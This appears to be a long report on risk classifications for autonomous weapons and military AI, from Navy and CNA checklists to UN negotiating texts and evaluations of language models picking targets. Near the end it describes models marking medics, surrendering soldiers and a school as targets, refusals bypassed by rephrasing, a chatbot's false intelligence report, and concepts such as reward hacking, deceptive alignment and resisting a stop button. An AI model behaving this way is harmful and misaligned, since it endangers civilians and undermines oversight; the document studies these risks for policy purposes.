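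The plan separates the general risks of AI technology from those of particular military uses. The general risks are unfairness and bias, results that nobody can predict or explain, and cyberattack or tampering. Two uses, autonomy and decision aids, have risks of their own. The Navy also wanted AI for optimization, such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance, but Lewis lists only the general risks for that use. The plan separates the two kinds of risk because the Navy needs companies and universities to help solve the general problems, but can study the dangers of its own missions through experiments.

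Lewis points out that some bias is deliberate and helpful. A dictation program that assumes its user is speaking English will work better for English speakers. Similarly, a classifier that leans toward "hostile" may be right for a base under daily attack but wrong for a training field at home. An instruction to remove all bias from the gun would therefore be a mistake.

The survey drone accident falls partly on each side of the division. Classifiers have a general weakness, which is that they can give a confident label to an unfamiliar object, but allowing a gun to fire on that label in airspace shared with friendly aircraft is a choice about one mission. If a manager assigned the accident to only one side, no one would be responsible for addressing the other cause.

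The plan, of which CNA published a revised edition in October 2019, proposes these main actions:

- Navy leaders should convene a board to examine the uses, benefits and risks of AI and to suggest operating concepts worth exploring.
- The Navy should run regular experiments with those concepts, including teams of people and machines.
- It should refine the concepts as the experiments produce results.
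- It should develop a rigorous way to assess the experiments, with close attention to whether operators trust the machine to the right degree.
- It should work with industry and universities on the general risks.
- It should make someone responsible for managing AI risks, both general and specific to each planned use.

The experiments look the most valuable. With the ammunition removed, the gun's crew could have a dozen unfamiliar friendly aircraft flown past it and learn in a day how the classifier labels them. But somebody has to think of trying unfamiliar aircraft, so a board or a responsible officer would need a list of things to try.

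### From 4,641 concerns to 565 questions

In *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) set out to list for the Navy what people should consider before they transfer a decision to an "intelligent autonomous system". The term covers decision aids and unarmed machines as well as weapons.

The CNA team compiled its lists by reading almost 200 documents and writing down every concern it found, rather than starting from a theory of failure. The documents included military targeting doctrine, national AI strategies, and publications by groups that want to ban autonomous weapons. They also covered self-driving cars, facial recognition, and software that advises on loans or parole. The team argued that facial recognition was relevant because picking a face out of a crowd is much the same task as picking out a target, and because the technology was already in use and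 doing harm.

This produced 4,641 entries in a spreadsheet. The team removed duplicates, split entries that contained more than one idea, and deleted concerns that autonomy does not introduce, that nobody could measure or act on, or that were neither legal nor ethical. That left 565 "risk elements" (a form at the front of the study gives 559), each written as a question. The team then grouped similar questions into 13 "dimensions".

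| Dimension | The main question, in brief |
|---|---|
| Standard semantics and concepts | Do developers, commanders and operators mean the same thing by the same words? |
| Continuity of legal accountability | Is a person answerable for the system at every moment, including handovers? |
| Degree of autonomy | Can users turn the autonomy up or down as the acceptable risk changes? |
| Necessity of autonomy | Does the system offer enough advantage over a non-autonomous one to justify its risks? |
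| Command and control | Can people keep control, and does the system fail safely if they lose it? |
| Protected persons and objects | Will anyone or anything be present that the system must not harm? |
| Pre-operational audit logs | Do records show where the data, code and hardware came from and who changed them? |
| Operational audit logs | Does the system record enough for investigators to reconstruct what happened? |
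| Human-machine teaming | Does the design make good use of human judgment? |
| Test and evaluation adequacy | Do the tests resemble the conditions of use? |
| Autonomy training and education | Does everyone involved understand the system well enough to avoid misusing it? |
| Mission duration and geographic extent | Will conditions change so much over time or distance that the risk assessment no longer holds? |
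| Civil and natural rights | Could biased data or software treat people unfairly? |

Finally, the team sent the list to specialists who review, test or introduce such systems for the military. Some objected to elements that contradicted their own organization's position. The team kept those elements because the list was meant to collect everyone's concerns and CNA had no authority to settle the disputes.

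CNA's most detailed guide to the risks of autonomy leaves out some safety risks because of how it was compiled. Stumborg and colleagues focused on legal and ethical risks because they thought the Pentagon already had processes for making weapons effective, though Lewis had complained two years earlier that ethics had overshadowed safety. Many safety questions stayed in, since killing the wrong people is also a legal and ethical matter. But the list excludes the loss of a $40,000 drone, which is hardly a legal or ethical matter, and a worn cable that blurs the gun's picture, which is not a risk that autonomy introduces. The list therefore supplements the military's system safety standard and cannot replace it.

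### From a question to a requirement

Most elements are yes-or-no questions, so they are easy to rewrite as contract language. "Can the system recognize a Red Cross?" becomes "The system shall recognize a Red Cross." A program office would go through all 565 questions, discard those that do not apply to its system, and divide the rest into two kinds of requirement. The system must meet a *threshold* requirement, and if it cannot, the program has to find more money, relax the requirement and accept the additional risk, or stop. An *objective* requirement is desirable, and the program meets it if resources allow.

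Any remaining risk passes to the commander who receives the system. Before an operation, the commander's staff, led by a military lawyer, would use the same questions as a checklist. The commander can take measures against each risk, accept it, or decide not to use the system, though not using it may also carry a risk.

Stumborg and colleagues wanted the Pentagon to make these requirements compulsory. Major programs have a few *key performance parameters*, attributes so important that the program must state them in measurable terms and test them. The team proposed a new one for every autonomous system, covering the technical features that make ethical use possible. They reasoned that policy seldom achieves much without enforcement, and that a contractor who misses a contractual requirement generally does not get paid. The congressional auditors' later survey gives this some support, because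 Pentagon projects did not always follow the AI guidelines, which were only a memo.

The team also recommended that the Pentagon maintain a joint list, update it every quarter and publish as much of it as possible, so that no program would have to start from scratch.

### Four questions for the counter-drone gun

One element is whether the program has documented the conditions that would require retesting a fielded system and given them to the user. For the gun, this could become: "The contractor shall give the crew a list of changes that require a new test, including the arrival of any aircraft type absent from the training pictures." The list would take a few days to write, so it should be a threshold requirement. Following it would also have saved the survey drone. But the engineer had to add the important part about new aircraft, and a list that mentioned only software updates would also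 have earned a "yes".

Another element is whether the system can tell when an object is outside its training set. A yes or no answer is not enough, because no detector catches everything. To use invented figures, the program might require the gun to hold fire and alert the operator on at least 80 percent of passes by aircraft types that the developers kept out of training, with 95 percent as an objective. At 80 percent, the detector still misses one unfamiliar aircraft in five, and someone has to accept that risk or reduce it by other means, such as the beacon lock.

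Stumborg and colleagues also ask whether the operator can stop an engagement that unfolds too fast to comprehend. In automatic mode, the operator has one second to use the gun's stop switch, which is too little time, but a hurried assessor would answer "yes" because the switch exists. Adding three seconds to the delay would help, but an attacking drone flying at 40 meters per second would come 120 meters closer in that time. The program manager might reasonably keep the short delay for massed attacks and accept the risk. The base commander would then inherit that risk, and could order the crew to use approval mode whenever friendly aircraft are flying.

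The last example is whether the operator can set a confidence level below which the system may not act without approval. The developers could easily add this setting and truthfully answer "yes", but it might not protect the survey drone, because the classifier could label the drone hostile with high confidence. To make the element useful, the program would have to test whether the classifier's high-confidence labels are accurate for unfamiliar aircraft.

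Other questions do not apply to a gun that fires only at drones. For example, it does not need to recognize a soldier who is surrendering. The engineers should be more cautious about dropping the question about medical aircraft, because the classifier can mistake a helicopter for a drone.

### The price of a long list

The main advantage of having 565 questions is that they prompt people to consider things they would have overlooked. The questions are also more specific than DoD's list of causes of failure. Stumborg and colleagues ask about objects outside the training set, conditions for a new test, and whether the training data suit the place where the system will operate. Any of these questions could lead someone to ask which aircraft the base flies.

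At ten minutes per question, a team would need about 94 hours just to decide which questions applied. If 200 applied and each took two days of work to answer properly, that would add 400 working days. A large missile program could do this much work. A small office buying a few guns in a hurry probably could not, and would be tempted to answer from memory. Some questions are especially easy to answer without checking. For example, an officer asked whether all commanders and users understand the concept of "brittleness" is very unlikely to write "no".

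CNA gave two good reasons for not ranking the elements: an element's importance depends on the operation, and the number of documents that mention it is a poor guide. Only two of the documents mentioned the ability to recognize a surrender, which can matter a great deal. CNA does say that threats to human health and safety come first when resources are short, but it does not mark the elements that concern such threats. A program could fill this gap with the severity levels from the military standard. For the gun, any question whose wrong answer could lead to a shot at a crewed helicopter would come before whether the program has documented its policy on keeping training data.

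Stumborg and colleagues suggest that the Pentagon, which has made traceability one of its ethical principles for AI, could define a "traceable" system as one for which an engineer can answer "yes" to all 53 questions about pre-operational records. But "yes" is the worrying answer to at least seven of them, including whether the program used waivers to get around safety rules and whether it used training data of suspect origin. Taken literally, the definition would count a system as traceable only if the engineer reported all of these problems.

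Mechanically rewriting questions as requirements can even create hazards. One element asks whether the system can detect that its operator is too stressed to decide soundly, and then make decisions by itself that would normally need human oversight. This is a useful question for a commander, but as a contract term ("The gun shall…") it would require the contractor to build a weapon that takes over from its crew at the worst moment, based on a guess about their state of mind. For each element, someone has to decide whether the capability is desirable before asking whether the system has it.

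The team expected the groups to cover everything without overlapping, but the survey drone's problem is spread over several of them. The question about objects outside the training set comes under the necessity of autonomy, and the one about new tests comes under pre-operational records. The suitability of the training data comes under testing, and "concept drift" comes under training and education.

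The question most relevant to the drone, listed under civil and natural rights, is whether developers look for "temporal bias", in which conditions change, perhaps imperceptibly, until the training data no longer represent them. The same dimension includes a question about automation bias. Stumborg and colleagues say this dimension is meant for systems other than lethal autonomous weapons, so an engineer working on a gun could reasonably discard all of it and miss both questions. Readers of the list should therefore discard individual elements rather than whole dimensions.

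The specialists who commented on the list proposed further uses for it, from design decisions to automated test cases. Their comments are evidence that the questions make sense to people who do this work, but not that answering them helps a program build a safer weapon. The team's method did not include a trial on a weapon program.

The division into threshold and objective requirements also makes it easy to accept a risk without noticing. Program managers work under cost and schedule pressure, and even with oversight boards involved, it is easier to call an expensive safeguard desirable than essential. Stumborg and colleagues acknowledge that a manager who sorts requirements this way tacitly accepts some risks, whereas the military's safety standard requires formal acceptance. If the detector for unfamiliar aircraft becomes an objective and the money runs out, the gun will go to the base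 without one, and perhaps nobody will have signed for the risk. A program that uses the list should put every unmet objective through the standard's acceptance process and give the commander the signed acceptance when it delivers the gun.

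## Classifications made for diplomats and regulators

Researchers at UNIDIR and elsewhere have written classifications for diplomats, and the governments that meet in Geneva have negotiated their own risk measures. Diplomats cannot control another country's engineers the way a program office can control a contractor, by writing CNA's questions into the contract and withholding payment if the answers are inadequate.

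### UNIDIR's taxonomy of 2023

*AI and International Security* (Puscas, 2023), written for UNIDIR, maps the risks of AI as the first half of a project on confidence-building measures. States use these measures to reduce mistrust and misreading between them, for example by exchanging information, allowing verification or limiting some of their military activities. The second half was to explore possible measures with governments and other parties. The taxonomy covers AI in international security generally, with weapons as only one part.

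| Cluster | Class | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks of the technology | Safety | Unintended failures that come from how AI systems are built and work | Specification problems, brittleness |
| | Cybersecurity | Deliberate attacks on how a system learns or acts | Attacks on confidentiality, integrity or availability |
| | Human-machine interaction | People misusing or misjudging a system | Automation bias, badly calibrated trust |
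| Risks to global security | Miscalculation | Uses of AI that distort decisions about force or damage relations between states | Forecasting tools, language models in intelligence work |
| | Escalation | AI that makes a conflict grow, whether or not anyone intended it | Nuclear risks, disinformation |
| | Proliferation | Misuse of AI to spread new weapons | Weapons of mass destruction, autonomous weapons |

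A specification problem arises when developers give a system a goal or rule that does not capture what they wanted. A brittle system works in familiar conditions but fails when those conditions change. An attack on confidentiality steals information, an attack on integrity alters what the system learns or does, and an attack on availability disables the system.

The classifier that misidentified the survey drone was brittle, and if an operator approved the shot, automation bias also played a part. The accident does not fit the second cluster, because it involved only one army and its own property. If the gun stood near a border and the bird-shaped drone belonged to the neighboring country, that country might take the shot for a deliberate attack and return fire, in which case the classifier's fault would have led to escalation.

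Puscas considered more general definitions of risk, such as the one from NIST, which combines an event's probability with the size of its consequences. For this project, though, Puscas counted as risks the ways in which AI could make armed conflict more likely or otherwise harm security between states. This choice leads toward confidence-building and away from design changes. Retraining the classifier would help, but the neighbor could not check the result, and the gun's owner would not hand over the pictures. The two governments could still tell each other about new aircraft near the border, keep a telephone line open between their headquarters, or agree to leave automatic mode off within ten kilometers of it. (These examples are invented. Puscas proposes no measures and ranks no risks, and leaves both to the parties concerned.)

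The first cluster mostly contains causes and the second mostly consequences, so a serious incident between states will usually belong in both. Puscas accepts this, and describes how poor robustness can lead to a malfunction and the malfunction to miscalculation. The overlap does no harm in an agenda for talks, but states that wanted to keep a register of incidents would have to record cause and consequence separately. Puscas borrowed the structure from a classification of security risks to commercial space missions, and mentions several alternatives, including a 2020 scheme from the research organization RAND that separates ethical and legal, operational, and strategic risks.

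### Accidents that no list contains

Seven years earlier, in a 2016 paper, UNIDIR had asked how far anyone could foresee such failures. Diplomats were then mostly discussing who would answer for an unlawful attack by a machine. UNIDIR pointed out that accidents also happen where responsibility is clear, and in situations outside the laws of war. It took its definition of failure almost word for word from the 2012 US directive and combined it with a theory of accidents from sociologist Charles Perrow's 1984 book *Normal Accidents*.

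A system is complex when its parts share so many connections that it is hard to tell which one caused a failure. It is tightly coupled when it has no slack, so what happens to one part immediately affects the next. In a system with both properties, a trivial error can become a disaster before the operators understand it, partly because they cannot see some of the interactions.

Suppose that two counter-drone guns at one base share their labels, and each gun's confidence rises when the labels match. The first gun labels a gull a hostile drone with 60 percent confidence. The second gun's own reading is inconclusive, so it adopts the label it receives from the first. The match raises the first gun's confidence to 90 percent. Either gun might pass every test that engineers run on it alone, and each crew sees what looks like independent confirmation. The closest of Johnson's root causes is "overwhelming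 complexity", which would not prompt anyone to examine the link between the guns.

UNIDIR concludes that accidents in such systems are inevitable, and cites Chernobyl, the loss of two space shuttles and the Deepwater Horizon explosion. These cases are weaker support than they seem, because at least one of the disasters was foreseen. Engineers warned about the seals on the shuttle *Challenger* the night before its launch, and managers went ahead anyway. Calling accidents inevitable also does not indicate how often they will happen, which matters a good deal to anyone deciding whether to field a gun. But diplomats need only the more modest claim that any list of possible accidents will leave some out.

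Measures that add slack can help against those accidents too, since they do not depend on knowing the cause. One would be a rule that neither gun may use the other's label. Another would be the telephone line across the border, because it gives the two governments a chance to find out what happened before they respond.

### A framework from climate science

Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), wanted to give regulators a way to compare risks as well as name them. They adapted the framework that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses, which divides a risk into four components. For a flood, the hazard is the high water, the exposure is the houses in its path, the vulnerability is their weak foundations, and the response is the flood wall. For an autonomous weapon, the components look like this:

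- *Hazard* is any source of possible harm. It includes the weapon's ammunition, its range, how long it operates, how much it decides by itself, whether it goes on learning in use, and weaknesses such as overfitting.
- *Exposure* covers everyone and everything within reach, from villagers and friendly troops to power plants and groundwater.
- *Vulnerability* is whatever makes them easy to harm. Troops may lack training, and residents may be unable to leave or may depend on medical devices.
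- *Response* covers the measures already in place, such as limits on where the weapon can operate, a remote off switch, certification and compulsory reporting.

Engineers' lists deal mostly with hazard and response. Exposure and vulnerability are useful additions, because the same gun is more dangerous beside a village than on a ship at sea. Blanchard and colleagues also count legal principles among the things exposed to harm. If the gun kills a villager, the assessor records harm both to a person and to the principle of distinguishing civilians from combatants, and could easily count one death twice.

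The factors within these components can add up, make each other worse or set each other off in a chain. Outside pressures can raise the total, as when politicians hurry a weapon to the front before testers have finished with it. Blanchard and colleagues also include the risks of regulation itself, such as a rule so strict that it keeps out a weapon that would have spared civilians. They give no formula for combining all this. The assessor judges severity, which generally depends on all four components, and likelihood, which depends mainly on hazard and response, and then looks up the pair in a risk matrix. They offer this one as an illustration, with likelihood running from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain):

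| Severity | 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

The matrix's probability bands are far too wide for weapons. In the earlier calculation, the gun had a chance of about 0.002 of firing on a crewed helicopter during its service life, which was a high risk under the US military standard. Under this matrix it would be a low risk, and so would a chance of 0.19. The matrix also doesn't specify a period, so a chance of 0.1 could mean 0.1 per day or 0.1 in twenty years, which are very different risks.

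Blanchard and colleagues borrow a useful correction from the risk researcher Terje Aven. Assessors also grade the knowledge behind each estimate as strong, medium or weak, so an unlikely event they know little about can rank with a likelier one they understand well. The gun's developers know little about how the classifier will label a helicopter that was not in its training data, so the estimate could move one column to the right, which would change the rating from low to high. This may be the framework's most valuable idea for trained models, because it keeps assessors from treating a guess as a measurement.

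A rating does not settle whether to allow the weapon. That depends on *risk appetite*, the amount of risk a community will accept for the sake of its aims. Blanchard and colleagues set no numerical threshold. They propose three possible verdicts (broadly acceptable, acceptable under some conditions, or unacceptable), with rules that range from voluntary codes of conduct to a complete ban. To reach a verdict, they suggest a formula from the legal theorist Robert Alexy, which in simplified notation is

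result = (I × P) / (C × Q).

I is how badly the weapon interferes with a principle, such as the protection of civilians, and P is the value the community places on that principle in general. C is how much a competing interest, such as defending the base, matters in the situation, and Q is the general value of that interest. A higher result means a stronger case for protecting the principle.

If P and Q are equal, and assessors score I and C as 1, 2 or 4, the result depends on how interference (I) compares with defense (C). Automatic mode beside a village scores 2 for interference. During a massed attack, defense scores 4, so the result is 0.5, which supports automatic mode. In a quiet week, defense scores 1, so the result is 2 and the gun should stay in approval mode. A sensible officer would make the same decisions without the formula. With it, the officer does have to record what was weighed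 against what, but an officer who wants automatic mode can get it by raising C. Blanchard and colleagues assign no values themselves, because states have not agreed on how risky these weapons are and any numbers could look arbitrary.

Blanchard and colleagues leave the thresholds to a forum that would include armed forces, civilians and humanitarian organizations, and would set them with the whole international community in mind. They doubt that this will be easy, since it is hard to say who belongs to a global community or what would entitle a forum to decide for it. Regulators in different countries may also rate the same weapon differently, and someone would have to check compliance with any threshold that states agreed on. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires legal reviews of new weapons, but Blanchard and colleagues are not sure these reviews suit the task.

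### Machine-learning terms for delegates

Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, brought another set of terms to the UN talks. Their white paper, a response to the diplomats' draft of September 2024, lists nine risks and pairs each with an assumption they consider mistaken. Several of the terms come from research on AI systems that pursue goals. *Reward hacking* means scoring well in a way the developers did not intend. In their example, a weapon tasked with reducing the sound of gunfire starts attacking construction sites and fireworks. *Deceptive alignment* means that a system behaves well in tests and differently in use.

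These terms give delegates reasons to doubt that a successful test shows a weapon is safe. However, the white paper supports them with invented scenarios, reports no tests of weapons, and does not specify which weapons each risk applies to. One of the nine risks is that a machine resists its stop button. This makes little sense for the gun's classifier, which only outputs a label, and more sense for software that plans a long mission. The survey drone is an example of a less dramatic risk, degradation, which is the loss of accuracy caused by distribution shift.

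Colijn and Podar want states to regulate the classification algorithm rather than the outcomes of the whole weapon. But News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out that not all autonomous weapons use AI. A rule limited to trained classifiers would therefore not cover some of them.

### Risk in the Geneva texts

In 2019 the UN expert group affirmed a set of guiding principles. Principle (g), which Blanchard and colleagues quote, makes risk assessment and mitigation part of designing, developing, testing and deploying new technology in any weapon. It includes no method for assessing risk and no threshold for unacceptable risk.

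In the more specific rolling text of December 2025, the expert group (the CCW GGE on LAWS) provisionally agreed to prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. Under the text, states should restrict other weapons' types of target, duration, area and number of engagements. People should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, and it should not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, for instance by learning in real time. Before deployment, states should test the weapon in realistic simulations and take measures against biased data and automation bias. They should also provide understandable displays, instructions and training to reduce the risk of unintended engagements.

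Most of these measures would suit the gun. Limiting it to one shot before the operator must authorize more could have saved a second survey drone flying behind the first, though not the first itself. The text does not mention telling crews about new friendly aircraft. It requires states to investigate only incidents that may have broken the law. An army that shoots down its own drone in an empty field has probably broken no law, so a state could follow the text and learn nothing from that accident.

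The experts kept revising the text. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists another rolling text from June 2026, a draft report from July and a revised draft from September 3, the day before the group adopted its final report. During the last session, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep provisions requiring these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, words that were not in the December text. According to a UN transcript, one delegation said most of these provisions were particularly important to it.

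They were cut from the text before the week ended. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia, the United States and others for weakening the text. It reports that the final version also omits the December text's references to design and development and to ethical considerations. The United States had sought flexibility, including on how people exercise judgment, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

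The loss of "design and development" is the change most likely to matter to an engineer. The 2019 principle placed risk assessment at that stage, when developers choose the classifier's training pictures and decide whether to fit a beacon lock. The chair of the talks was more favorable, telling delegates that the report contains a broad range of risk mitigation measures for various stages of a weapon's life, based on a requirement that the weapon's use and anticipated effects can be understood, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Both accounts can be right, because a state can hardly test or review a weapon it has not designed, even if the text doesn't mention design.

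Türkiye had reservations about the definition and also stated for the record that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standards, according to a UN transcript.

The November conference gave the experts two more years, in which they may recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol, as A News reports. About 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports, citing Reuters. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a protocol. Until states agree on one, the experts' risk measures are binding only where they repeat duties that states already have under the laws of war.

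### Managing the risk or banning the weapon

Supporters of risk-based regulation want stricter rules for more dangerous weapons. The Red Cross wants some outright bans, but an example from the head of its weapons unit, Laurent Gisel, supports the risk-based approach. In an AFP interview carried by Head Topics as *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*, Gisel described missile defenses on warships that can respond automatically, with soldiers overseeing the system but not approving each shot. He thinks the risks remain relatively limited on the high seas, against missiles with identifiable signatures. He worries more about munitions that search for an enemy radar and dive onto it, because the radar may stand on infrastructure that civilians also use. One rule for both weapons would probably be too strict for the missile defenses or too lax for the munitions.

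Critics reply that some weapons should be ruled out before anyone assesses them. The ICRC (2026) wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable, or that are designed or used to target people directly. Gisel objects that weapons that target people reduce a person to sensor data and let a machine process determine who dies. A lower error rate would not answer this objection, which applies even when the weapon kills the intended person. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, talks would stall while armed forces fielded more of these weapons.

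Blanchard and colleagues make a good case that banning unpredictable weapons still requires assessing risk. Predictability is a matter of degree, and the Red Cross itself has proposed banning weapons whose effects people cannot "sufficiently" understand, so somebody has to decide how much understanding is sufficient. Blanchard and colleagues add that even a highly unpredictable weapon might be acceptable under certain conditions if it could do hardly any harm.

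This answer is much weaker for weapons aimed at people, because an inspector can see what a weapon is built to attack without estimating a probability. Here the two sides do disagree. Alexy's formula supports a ban when the result is high enough, but an urgent military need lowers the result. The Red Cross wants a prohibition that no such need could override.

The two approaches overlap. In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the March session, Stop Killer Robots asked states to negotiate the text, including its section on testing and bias, into a legally binding instrument, so campaigners for a ban also want mitigation. Blanchard and colleagues' scheme includes complete prohibition as an option. Both approaches would probably allow the counter-drone gun, with limits, because it fires at objects in a fixed area. If its owners reprogrammed it to shoot people climbing the base's fence, the Red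 Cross would want it banned, while a risk assessor would first ask who climbs the fence and how often the classifier misidentifies them.

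## Decision-support software, general-purpose models and systems that keep learning

The counter-drone gun's classifier has one task and three labels, and it stays the same until its developers retrain it. Most of the taxonomies so far assume software like this. Johnson and the CNA team also covered decision aids, but mainly ones built for a particular job. Militaries now also use commercial models that will answer almost any question, and some researchers expect weapons that keep learning in service. Many of the older categories still apply to these systems, but some important failures don't clearly fit any of them.

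### Scope, data and people

*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) offers commanders a short framework for decision-support systems. It defines decision support as software that a person uses to make a decision, which excludes the program that steers a missile. The products reviewed, mostly American, map friendly and enemy forces, propose artillery targets or plans, or predict events such as uprisings, and many do more than one of these.

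The framework has three classes of concern: whether everyone knows what the system is for, whether the data support its conclusions, and how people and the system work together.

| Class | Concern | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Change of context | Models tend to fail in settings unlike their training data |
| Scope | Prediction | Human decisions do not follow well-understood physical laws |
| Scope | Unclear limits | Operators stretch a flexible system to tasks that nobody has tested |
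| Scope | Irreducible uncertainty | More data cannot settle some questions |
| Data | Quality | Opinions and intentions show only indirectly, in what people say and do |
| Data | Skew | One busy sensor, or an enemy who hides well, distorts the picture |
| Data | Scarcity | The records contain few uprisings and few of an enemy's best weapons |
| People and system | False expectations | Language models state falsehoods confidently and invent reasons for them |
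| People and system | Human bias | Operators defer to the machine |
| People and system | Organizational bias | Leaders expect faster decisions from fewer people |

Several of these are familiar, such as a change of context, which is distribution shift and includes the survey drone case. But irreducible uncertainty is missing from Johnson's root causes, because the aids she considers are mostly used for questions about the present that already have an answer, such as whether the object in front of the gun is a friendly drone. Whether an enemy will attack next week may depend on a decision the enemy has not made yet, and retraining cannot remove that uncertainty.

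Probasco and colleagues suggest that the software show operators that unrest followed in 90 percent of the past cases in which certain signs were present, rather than a 90 percent chance of an uprising. This is better, but the operator also needs to know the number of cases. If unrest followed in nine cases out of ten, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 55 percent to nearly 100 percent. Uprisings are rare, so counts this small will be common.

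Organizational bias is the other useful addition. Probasco and colleagues cite reports that staff used Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli targeting systems, under extensive oversight before October 2023, but that a policy change then led them to stop reviewing targets one by one. An investigator using Johnson's list might record "operator error", although the operators were doing what their organization wanted.

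The recommendations are mostly for commanders and their units. A commander should set criteria for when and where a unit may use the system, and withdraw it when conditions change, much as commanders already adjust rules of engagement. Operators should train and practice, and those involved in lethal decisions might also have to pass an exam. Leaders should frequently certify the unit as a whole and keep records of the system's performance. Each unit should have an AI safety officer, who would also document incidents. The military should consider publishing some incident reports, partly because a rival state used to seeing them might be less likely to mistake a malfunction for an attack.

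Buyers get less detailed advice, which is to confine a language model to a defined set of tasks, test it under different conditions and tell users where it performs badly. The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI* similarly proposes approving a model for specific uses instead of declaring it safe for government use in general.

Probasco and colleagues acknowledge that all five recommendations concern people, not technology. The US safety standard ranks such measures last. A commander could carry out every recommendation and still need an engineered safeguard like the gun's beacon lock.

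### What militaries already use

Developers train a general-purpose model on a very broad range of material so that users can give it many different tasks. Large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are the best-known examples, and many also interpret pictures. Militaries already use them in work that leads to attacks. AP's *As Israel uses US-made AI models in war, concerns arise* reports that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level before the Hamas attack of October 2023. Israel says its analysts independently examine the targets that AI helps identify. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) cites reports that American forces used Claude in the war with Iran through the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform.

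*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an incident in the spring of 2026 in which the US military planned to send armed personnel aboard a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Aircraft had already taken off. An analyst had asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo, and it had combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the material, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product.

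The second use of AI may have been as dangerous as the first. A standard format makes a chatbot's guess look like the other reports an officer receives, most of which somebody has presumably checked. Because the chatbot only informed an analyst, an engineer applying the US safety standard might also have placed it in one of the two mildest control categories and so required little or no safety testing.

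Checking such work also takes time. In tests that Anthropic ran on its own models, Claude Mythos Preview assessed a typical file of about 37,000 words in 11 minutes. A human analyst would need about two and a half hours just to read it. Checking every assessment against the original file would therefore use up most of the time that the model saved, so commanders will be tempted to have only a few checked.

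General-purpose models that control weapons are at an earlier stage. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, said in March 2026 in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that the Pentagon was not using language models to power autonomous weapons. Jacobs's *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* describes a test by the startup Scout AI in which a large model planned a mission and delegated parts of it to smaller models aboard a ground vehicle and several drones, one of which blew up an unarmed truck. The company estimated that its system was at least a year from ready to deploy.

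### The Vals AI tests

In November 2026, Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov of Vals AI, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models, published a study of how such models behave when asked to find military targets in pictures. They tested 14 models, including the latest from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in three experiments.

The first used real drone footage from YouTube and close to 200 drone's-eye views of an invented battlefield in eastern Ukraine, which an image model had made more realistic, according to Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*. The pictures included civilians and civilian infrastructure. In nearly 400 simulations, some models repeatedly marked ambulances, medics treating the wounded and soldiers with their hands up as targets. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro marked at least one target in 79 percent of trials, Claude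 Opus 5.5 in 71 percent and GPT-6 Astra in 6 percent. Because any target counts, these figures measure how readily a model answered, not the share of civilians it would have marked.

In the second experiment, the models saw the apparent results of their answers. Whenever a model reported a person in a picture, the next picture showed the same place after a simulated strike, with craters and people lying still. GPT-6 Astra stopped cooperating in round 7, GPT-6.1 Sol in round 9 and Claude Opus 5.5 in round 18. Five other models continued until the experiment ended after more than 30 rounds.

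In the third, each model was given real satellite images of part of southern Iran, some as recent as 2025, and had to pick out military objectives in 32 trials. The area included a primary school in Minab that stands beside a military compound but has been separated from it by a wall for years. A US strike hit the school on February 28, 2026, and killed more than 100 children.

| Model | Trials in which it marked the school |
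|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 34% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 31% |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 0% |

Refusals were unreliable throughout the study. Models that refused a request in one form often accepted it in another, and under those conditions all three OpenAI models marked the school in some trials. The companies' separate safety filters blocked none of the requests.

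The 32 trials all concerned one school, so they show how consistently a model misjudges that site, not how often it would mark schools in general. A model that never marks this school could still mark another with a less visible playground. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) presents a benchmark built for broader comparisons. Language models choose targets over several turns of a simulated conflict, and the benchmark measures how often they choose civilian and dual-use targets.

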